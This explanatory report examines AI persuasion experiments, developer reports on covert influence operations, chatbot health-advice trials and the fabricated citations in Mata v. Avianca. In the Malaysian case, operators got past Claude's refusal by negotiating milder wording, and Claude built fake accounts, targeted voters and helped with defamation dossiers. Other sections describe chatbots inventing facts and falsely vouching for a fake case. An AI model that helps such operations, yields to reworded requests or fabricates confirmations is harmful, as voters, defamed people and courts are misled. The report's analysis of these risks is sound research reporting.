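The blog post about Shambaugh attacked one man's reputation, whereas political campaigners want to change what a whole electorate thinks. A covert influence operation is an organized attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, for example through a foreign propaganda site that poses as a local newspaper.

The fear that language models will transform political influence campaigns combines the claim that a model can change somebody's mind in conversation with the claim that covert campaigns using models reach many people and change their views. The first claim, which researchers can test by experiment, has much better support. Most of the evidence on the second comes from AI companies' investigations of their own customers.

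### What makes a model persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

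Chats raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points. Someone who would otherwise have rated a plan to raise fuel tax at 35 would typically rate it at about 44. That person would still oppose the plan, so the figure doesn't measure the share of people who change sides.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the chats more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
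|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o's version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most promising reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the large difference in their persuasiveness seems to come from the second stage of training, in which developers reward preferred answers. Adding personal details barely made political messages more persuasive, although it made phishing emails much more effective.

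The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would persuade the participant. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get most of the benefit without a frontier model, and no developer could stop them by closing their account.

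The most persuasive chats contained the most factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue using facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the chats more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make facts up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply dozens of facts for one side runs out of accurate ones, although the experiments did not test this.

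### The contest with debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well frontier models and skilled people could persuade others in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted participants' views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person.

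The models' main advantage was volume. They answered in about 294 words within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. About eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, made no clear difference to their results. But when the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

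Professional canvassers were 5.9 points less persuasive than the models on political issues. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

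These results are impressive, but they come from a preprint, a paper released before peer review. Six of its eight authors also worked on the 2025 experiments, so it does not independently confirm them. The setting also favored the models. Canvassers presumably work mostly by speaking, and here they had to type to strangers without pasting in prepared text. Giving away part of a pound a researcher has just handed over is also much easier than agreeing to a monthly donation.

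### An election platform aimed at Malaysia

The covert campaigns using models that developers have published involved a great deal of effort, but most reached a small audience. Even if a model can beat a champion debater, there is little sign in these cases that such campaigns are winning many people over.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, the operators of an account used Claude to build and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. In their documents, the operators advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

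Claude helped with nearly every part of the operation. It wrote software that combined census data with millions of voter records, so that the operators could target disputes over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. It also helped build and manage about 1,000 fake accounts on X, which imitated ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign.

The operators also ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Claude rewrote genuine Malaysian reports for it, and the operators published them under invented names. They also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed. The operation also produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

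Claude refused some of the requests and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building. The refusals slowed them, but they stopped using Claude only when Anthropic removed the account.

The operators' dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify this figure, and even an accurate count would be weak evidence of reach among voters, because the platform existed partly to manufacture views. Its users could set how many views each politician should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into genuine communities.

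Firms sold fake followers long before language models existed. Claude probably saved this firm the cost of several programmers and writers, but could not get it readers.

### How far other operations spread

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a campaign rated 1 stays within one community or platform, while one rated 6 leads to a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. The Malaysian platform received a 2. In 2026, the two companies reported four other operations that spread further.

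| Operation | What the model did | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Built software, ran accounts, rewrote news | No sign of genuine communities | 2 |
| Fake Israeli think tank, run from Russia | Wrote social media posts | Few views for most posts; some Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 subscribers | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Videos on several channels; no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
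| Seven invented journalists, run from Iran | Edited articles and wrote to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Fake research centre in Latin America, run from Russia | Mostly wrote internal reports | Press stories and comments by politicians | 5 |

The Bangladeshi operation is the clearest case of a model replacing staff. According to Anthropic, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a program requested fake stories in fixed batches. The stories were for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy, and the operator boasted that "no one knows the news is fake."

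But the two operations with the highest ratings relied less on models for the material the public read. The Russian research centre hired local researchers, who wrote most of its original material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared both operations to sophisticated pre-AI campaigns, except that a model made some of the work easier.

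One of the Russian group's schemes depended little on fluent text, and its forged official emails would probably have worked just as well in 2015, before large language models were available. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* describes how the group's members posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The group reported that some schools complied and sent photographs. Stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

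The Iranian operation also reached readers by getting its articles accepted at real outlets. Its operators gave ChatGPT English drafts to adapt for particular publications, then had it write the pitches. Editors at those outlets could have prevented much of the harm by checking who the writers were. The operators also generated social media comments, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI found little sign that these attracted much engagement. OpenAI could not establish who was behind the operation, though Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that it looked like the work of a commercial firm.

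The fake Israeli think tank was a cruder attempt to appear respectable. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that its operators had copied 34 of the 36 website articles that OpenAI sampled, and that one paper on migration policy carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts directing people to the site and to remove phrases that might reveal a Russian speaker.

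### What threat reports can't show

People who run influence campaigns have reason to exaggerate their success to whoever pays them. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian group asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that the group could take credit for, even if it had not been involved. OpenAI could not confirm all of the group's claims, including one about fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia.

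Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. Neither company can see what propagandists do with open-weight models on their own computers. Companies may also prefer to expose some campaigns more than others. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described campaigns run by accounts that were probably Chinese. One campaign amplified American complaints about data centres' electricity use. The report may well be accurate, but OpenAI needs those data centres and so may have had its own reason to publicise the campaign.

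The Breakout Scale rates influence campaigns by how far they spread. No operation in OpenAI's first report of this kind, in 2024, scored above 2, but the highest score in 2026 was 5. That rise is worrying, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed or whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. The Russian research centre scored 5 because politicians commented on its activities.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that the use of AI to manipulate people in the real world is documented but not widespread. Threat reports published since then describe more cases, some more ambitious, but give no rate of use that would overturn that conclusion.

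### The midterm elections of November 2026

The best-documented political use of AI in the American midterms was open advertising by the campaigns themselves. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political adverts. A week before the vote, the project had found 220 adverts made at least partly with AI, on which more than $137 million had been spent. Spending on such adverts in the whole 2024 cycle was less than $50,000. Only 27% of the 220 adverts carried a disclaimer.

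The $137 million covers any advert with some AI-made material, including harmless ones, so it does not measure deception. Some researchers think that deceptive deepfakes were less widespread than feared and that most of the material was closer to caricature. Even caricature can mislead. In North Carolina, a state senator's advert showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, a yoga studio owner, in physically impossible poses. The advert carried a disclaimer, but she said that supporters asked her why she had agreed to be filmed.

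*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a policy institute. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a suspicious clip is genuine may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

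Foreign operations may also have become harder to find. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that the federal government was cooperating less with its state and industry partners ahead of the vote. If fewer people are looking for campaigns, finding only a few is weaker evidence that few exist.

These sources describe what campaigns produced and how well chatbots were prepared, not how people voted. To find out whether AI changed any results, researchers would have to compare voters who saw the material with similar voters who did not.

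### Attention, fading and access

Hackenburg and colleagues discuss why laboratory effects may be much larger than anything a real campaign achieves. They paid their participants, who spent a median of 14 minutes in a political conversation. Voters at home can leave at any time, and a campaign has to compete for their attention with entertainment, family and other campaigns.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, the researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A few months after the fundraising test, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a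 new donation.

Reach can matter more than persuasive skill. Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to chat with its bot, and 1% of them have a full conversation. If those 10,000 people move by 12.9 points, average opinion among the million moves by about 0.13 points, and by about 0.02 points once the effect has faded. If half the voters notice an ordinary advert and it moves each of them by only half a point, the average at first moves by 0.25 points.

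The usual reply is that reaching voters is no longer the obstacle, because people now seek out chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues say that hundreds of millions of people use them every week, including to talk about politics. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) cites an American survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. In the invented example, if 300,000 of the million voters used a chatbot that moved each of them by one point, the average would shift by 0.3 points. A slight slant in a popular chatbot could therefore shift average opinion more than a highly persuasive chatbot that few people use.

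This reply is strong, but it applies mainly to the companies that run the chatbots. The operators of the Malaysian platform could use Claude to write propaganda, but that gave them no control over its answers to other people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the firms supplying the models could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Outsiders have to influence the answers indirectly, by changing the material the models draw on. American political groups have already begun to study which sources chatbots cite about candidates, and articles planted under false names could also be used to influence what chatbots tell voters.

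Most people who ask a chatbot about an election are not talking to one that has been instructed to change their views, so the laboratory figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary answer. But regular users have repeated conversations, and the experiments have not shown whether these would keep the effect from fading. Users also might not notice a slant that relied on false claims. In the 2026 experiments, how strongly participants felt that the chatbot had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

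## Health advice from chatbots

When someone asks a chatbot about a rash or a headache, the company that runs it normally wants the answer to be right, unlike the people behind fraud or propaganda.

OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, an NPR story from March 2026. In April, HealthDay (2026) cited a poll by KFF, an American health research group, in which about a third of adults used AI for health advice. Even rare errors matter with this many users. If one in a million of ChatGPT's daily health users came to serious harm, that would be 40 people a day, though neither figure measures the actual rate of harm.

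### The Oxford trial

People using a chatbot may not reach the right answer even when the chatbot can give it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this gap in a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford. In late 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be involved and what kind of help to seek. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. One concerned a new mother who felt constantly exhausted and out of breath, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

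Three doctors had agreed on the right kind of help for each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

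When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of help 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right help in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right help about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in a little under half of cases.

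Most of the models' knowledge was lost on the way to the final answer.

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 95% |
| Model talks with a participant | 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 35% |

Participants often left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

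Participants also struggled to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about 34% of these were right. About 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were right, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

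### Two descriptions of one headache

One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Two participants told a chatbot about a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a bad headache. One called it the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly advised going to hospital. The other called it "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

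The likely explanation is that medical textbooks describe this kind of bleed as the "worst headache ever", so a model trained on them has learned to link the phrase with an emergency. A terrible headache with sensitivity to light could also be a migraine, for which a dark room is sensible advice. The second participant could not have known that the choice of adjective mattered. A doctor would have asked how suddenly the headache began. Bean told KIOS that doctors are trained to ask about symptoms that patients might not think to mention.

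A chatbot can give different answers to the same message, so one pair of conversations doesn't prove that the adjective changed the advice. Bean and colleagues called this an extreme case, but it shows how a model with the right knowledge can still give dangerous advice if it answers before asking enough questions.

OpenAI replied that it had since phased out the model used in the trial and that its newer models were significantly better at answering health questions, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may ask about their own health differently from how they ask about an invented case. They would have more reason to be thorough than participants paid £2.25, but they might also be frightened or confused.

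A GP who co-authored the trial argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. Improving the models' medical knowledge alone would probably not have helped these participants much, because the models already recognised the conditions when given the full scenario. A newer model might help more if it asked better questions and made the most important advice harder to miss.

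### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing its triage, meaning its judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 30 cases, each with and without findings such as blood test results (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They made 16 variations of each of the 60 descriptions by changing the patient's race or sex, adding an obstacle such as poor insurance, or adding a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". For each variation, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

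ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%), recommending seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The 64 answers covered only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health didn't underrate any.

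In the asthma case, the model's response described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

ChatGPT Health also handled suicide risk inconsistently. It can display a banner with a crisis line number. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only his symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 answers when the message also included normal blood test results, which are no reason to withhold the number.

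OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. The prompt made the model choose a single letter and did not let it ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these constraints mattered by giving the Mount Sinai cases to six other models in several formats.

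| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

All the answers counted in the 50% advised the patient to get medical help the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The AI models that graded the answers counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours", so the 50% supports the original finding less than it seems to.

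Forcing a model to choose from lettered options can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on their own asthma scenario. The model chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely.

Doctors also disagreed about how urgent some cases were. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would have delayed treatment in the cases whose urgency ChatGPT Health underrated. A doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient necessarily had to go straight to the emergency department. If that doctor is right, most of the 33 failures are disagreements about medical standards.

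OpenAI's objection is therefore partly right, and the 52% should not be read as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But it doesn't explain all the failures. The other five all involved a diabetic patient whose message included blood results showing ketoacidosis. In the same format, the six other models recommended the emergency department for this patient every time. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested them on only one of the 16 variations, and could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region.

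### Leading questions and links to clinics

An audit in *BMJ Open* tested chatbots on general health questions, including ones about cancer, vaccines and nutrition, whereas the Oxford and Mount Sinai researchers used invented patients with particular symptoms. The auditors put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, and two experts rated each of the 250 answers. Nearly half the answers were problematic. About 30% were "somewhat problematic", mostly because they lacked context, and 19.6% were "highly problematic", meaning inaccurate or misleading.

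The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading answers and used free versions from February 2025, as The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* explains. The results therefore do not show the error rate for ordinary questions or for current models. The lead author, Nicholas Tiller, defended the wording, arguing that people who already believe in raw milk's benefits will ask about it in a way that reflects that belief, according to HealthDay.

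Experts rated 32% of the answers to open-ended questions as highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. When users asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, the chatbots often said that these were unproven but still suggested herbal remedies or special diets, and some pointed users to clinics that sell such treatments. In 25 attempts, the chatbots never produced a fully accurate list of references. Inaccurate references from chatbots have also got lawyers into trouble.

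In a study from November 2026, researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. According to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), the answers contained 5,025 links, and 23.4% of them led to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 24% for ChatGPT, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Grok had the most problematic answers in the *BMJ Open* audit, so a chatbot that rarely links to such businesses can still give poor advice.

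A link to a clinic does not prove that the answer was wrong, since a chatbot could cite the clinic's claim to reject it. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that nobody had asked about. The researchers believe these clinics created pages about stem cells to attract search traffic. If so, the chatbot's answers may partly work as advertisements for the clinics, even though its developer never intended this.

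### Why a high exam score is not enough

Developers often test models with questions from medical licensing exams. These questions state the relevant facts clearly and usually offer a few possible answers. But a patient using a chatbot has to work out which facts matter, describe them, understand the reply and act on it.

Bean and colleagues compared the two situations directly by giving the same three models 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results on individual scenarios barely predicted how real people would do. Testing a chatbot with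 simulated patients is cheap, but here it would have overstated how well the chatbots helped real people.

Even a chatbot that communicated perfectly could score highly and still be unsafe, because most symptoms are not emergencies. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a headache and 20 of them have a bleed around the brain. The invented figures below compare three chatbots.

| | Sends nobody to hospital | Sends few people | Sends many people |
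|---|---|---|---|
| People sent to hospital | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Bleeds caught | 0 | 12 | 19 |
| Bleeds missed | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Unnecessary trips | 0 | 188 | 1,981 |
| Answers that were right | 99.8% | 98.0% | 80.2% |

The chatbot with the highest score misses all 20 bleeds. The one with the lowest score catches 19, seven more than the middle one, but it also sends about 1,800 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or roughly 256 for each extra bleed it catches.

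False reassurance is usually worse than a false alarm for the person who receives it, because a missed bleed can kill. But false alarms also do harm by frightening people and filling emergency departments, which can delay care for others. Users may also start to ignore a chatbot that always recommends a doctor. Michael Foote, a doctor at a New York cancer centre, described patients who arrived in tears because a chatbot had told them they had six to twelve months to live.

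A developer can reduce a chatbot's false alarms by accepting more missed emergencies, or the reverse, but more information about the patient can sometimes reduce false alarms without increasing missed emergencies. When ChatGPT Health received only symptoms and history, it recommended too much care in 95% of its answers about patients who could safely stay at home. Adding test results and other findings cut this to 34% and did not clearly change how often it underrated emergencies. Few people have blood results at home, but a chatbot could ask for a temperature or a pulse.

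### A second opinion for clinicians in Kenya

Some of the best evidence that language models can improve care comes from AI Consult, a tool for clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can ignore. The officer must read a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

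*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a selection of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. That is about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, because the doctors judged the visits from records and the tool also points out gaps in the records. Several authors worked for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

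A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,691 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted the comparison, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. They found no sign that the tool was unsafe and concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

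The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool did improve the quality of decisions. So few treatments failed in either group that better decisions may have had little room to improve short-term results. The count would also miss benefits that take longer than 14 days to appear.

AI Consult avoids much of what went wrong in Oxford because the clinical officer examines the patient, knows which findings to record and can reject a bad suggestion. But giving a trained person a good model isn't always enough. An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when officers clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. They also ignored many correct suggestions, so Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically.

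### Compared with no advice at all

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. He argues that many people cannot easily see or afford a doctor, so it is often fair to compare a chatbot's advice with no advice at all. According to KIOS, he called the advice from AI tools "substantially better than nothing". For example, a man who would have ignored his chest pain is better off if a chatbot persuades him to call an ambulance, even if it also gives him wrong explanations for the pain.

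The Oxford trial does not refute this argument, because it had no group that went without information. Its control group could use anything except the study's chatbots. But anyone who can open a chatbot can usually open a search engine, and the trial found that chatbots had no advantage over that. Wachter's case is strongest for people who would not have looked anything up or could not have understood what they found. It is weaker when a chatbot's reassurance keeps someone away from a doctor they could have seen.

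The risk also depends on how a person uses the advice. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, advises against using chatbots to judge an emergency but recommends them before or after an appointment. A patient who uses a chatbot to prepare questions still sees a doctor who can correct its mistakes.

### Tests from 2026

Newer models do better on some tests, but they still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, July 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Doctors who did not know which chatbot had written each answer judged 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers acceptable, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74% for Grok 4.1. On the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of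 cases, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%.

Xiao and colleagues included far more emergencies than a chatbot would normally be asked about, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They also judged only the text of the answers, so the study can't show whether patients would have supplied the right information or followed the advice.

A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while doctors watched every conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set out in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, Google's parent company paid for it, and patients who use a chatbot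 at home do not have a doctor watching.

More specialised tools may also help people decide where to seek care. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study which found that patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using an AI platform to assess their symptoms. This finding does not show that a general-purpose chatbot would have the same effect.

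### The man who ate bromide

In 2025, doctors in Seattle published the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, which he bought online. Three months later, he went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations.

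His blood tests established the poisoning, but the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it is weaker because the doctors could not see his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses unrelated to food. The man may have received a reasonable answer to a chemistry question and applied it to his diet, a misunderstanding similar to those between some of the Oxford participants and their chatbots.

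The case shows that someone can consult a chatbot, misunderstand or trust its answer, and be badly hurt. It also gives developers something specific to test, such as whether a model asks what a chemical is for before suggesting a substitute. It can't show how often this happens or what the man would have done without ChatGPT, since he might have found the same idea on a website.

Single cases of benefit have the same limits. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a baby's possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The baby may well have been treated because of the tool, but measuring the average benefit took a trial with thousands of patients, which showed that any such benefit over two weeks was probably modest.

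## Invented citations and legal advice

Mistakes in court papers are easier to catch than mistakes in health advice, because the other side usually pays someone to look for them. In the case that made chatbots' invented citations famous, the opposing lawyers noticed them within two weeks.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier rulings in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

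Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit. It gave him general statements but no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", all of which assumed that such rulings existed. Castel (2023), the judge in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca had not read any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they could not find most of them. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the rulings, the two men sent in extracts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight.

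Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases. Schwartz first implied that this answer had misled him before he filed. Later he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicions. In either case, the answer could not verify the citation, because it came from the same program that had invented the case. Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, but he did not disclose this.

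Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a ruling. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had owned up promptly, so the penalty was at least partly for standing by the fake cases. Nobody seems to have meant to deceive the court at first, but Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have checked each citation before filing.

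### How a model composes a citation

American case citations follow a fixed format. In "905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012)", the first number is the volume, the letters after it name a series of law reports, the next number is the page, and the brackets give the court and year. A model learns from many such citations which parts tend to occur together. For example, publishers issue the volumes in date order, so a volume number is a good clue to the year. When a user asks for a case about a bankrupt airline, the model can write a passenger's surname, an airline's name and numbers that fit the pattern, without checking the result against a list of real judgments.

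Castel looked up what was really printed at the places ChatGPT had cited.

| Invented case | Court and year ChatGPT gave | Real case at that place |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 | 11th Circuit, 2019 | *J.D. v. Azar*, D.C. Circuit, 2019 |
| *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 | 2nd Circuit, 1999 | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, 3rd Circuit, 1999 |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | Federal trial court in Washington, D.C., 2012 | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, same court, 2012 |

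The year is right every time. The volume, page, court and year given for *Petersen* all belong to one real ruling, and only the parties, judge and contents are made up.

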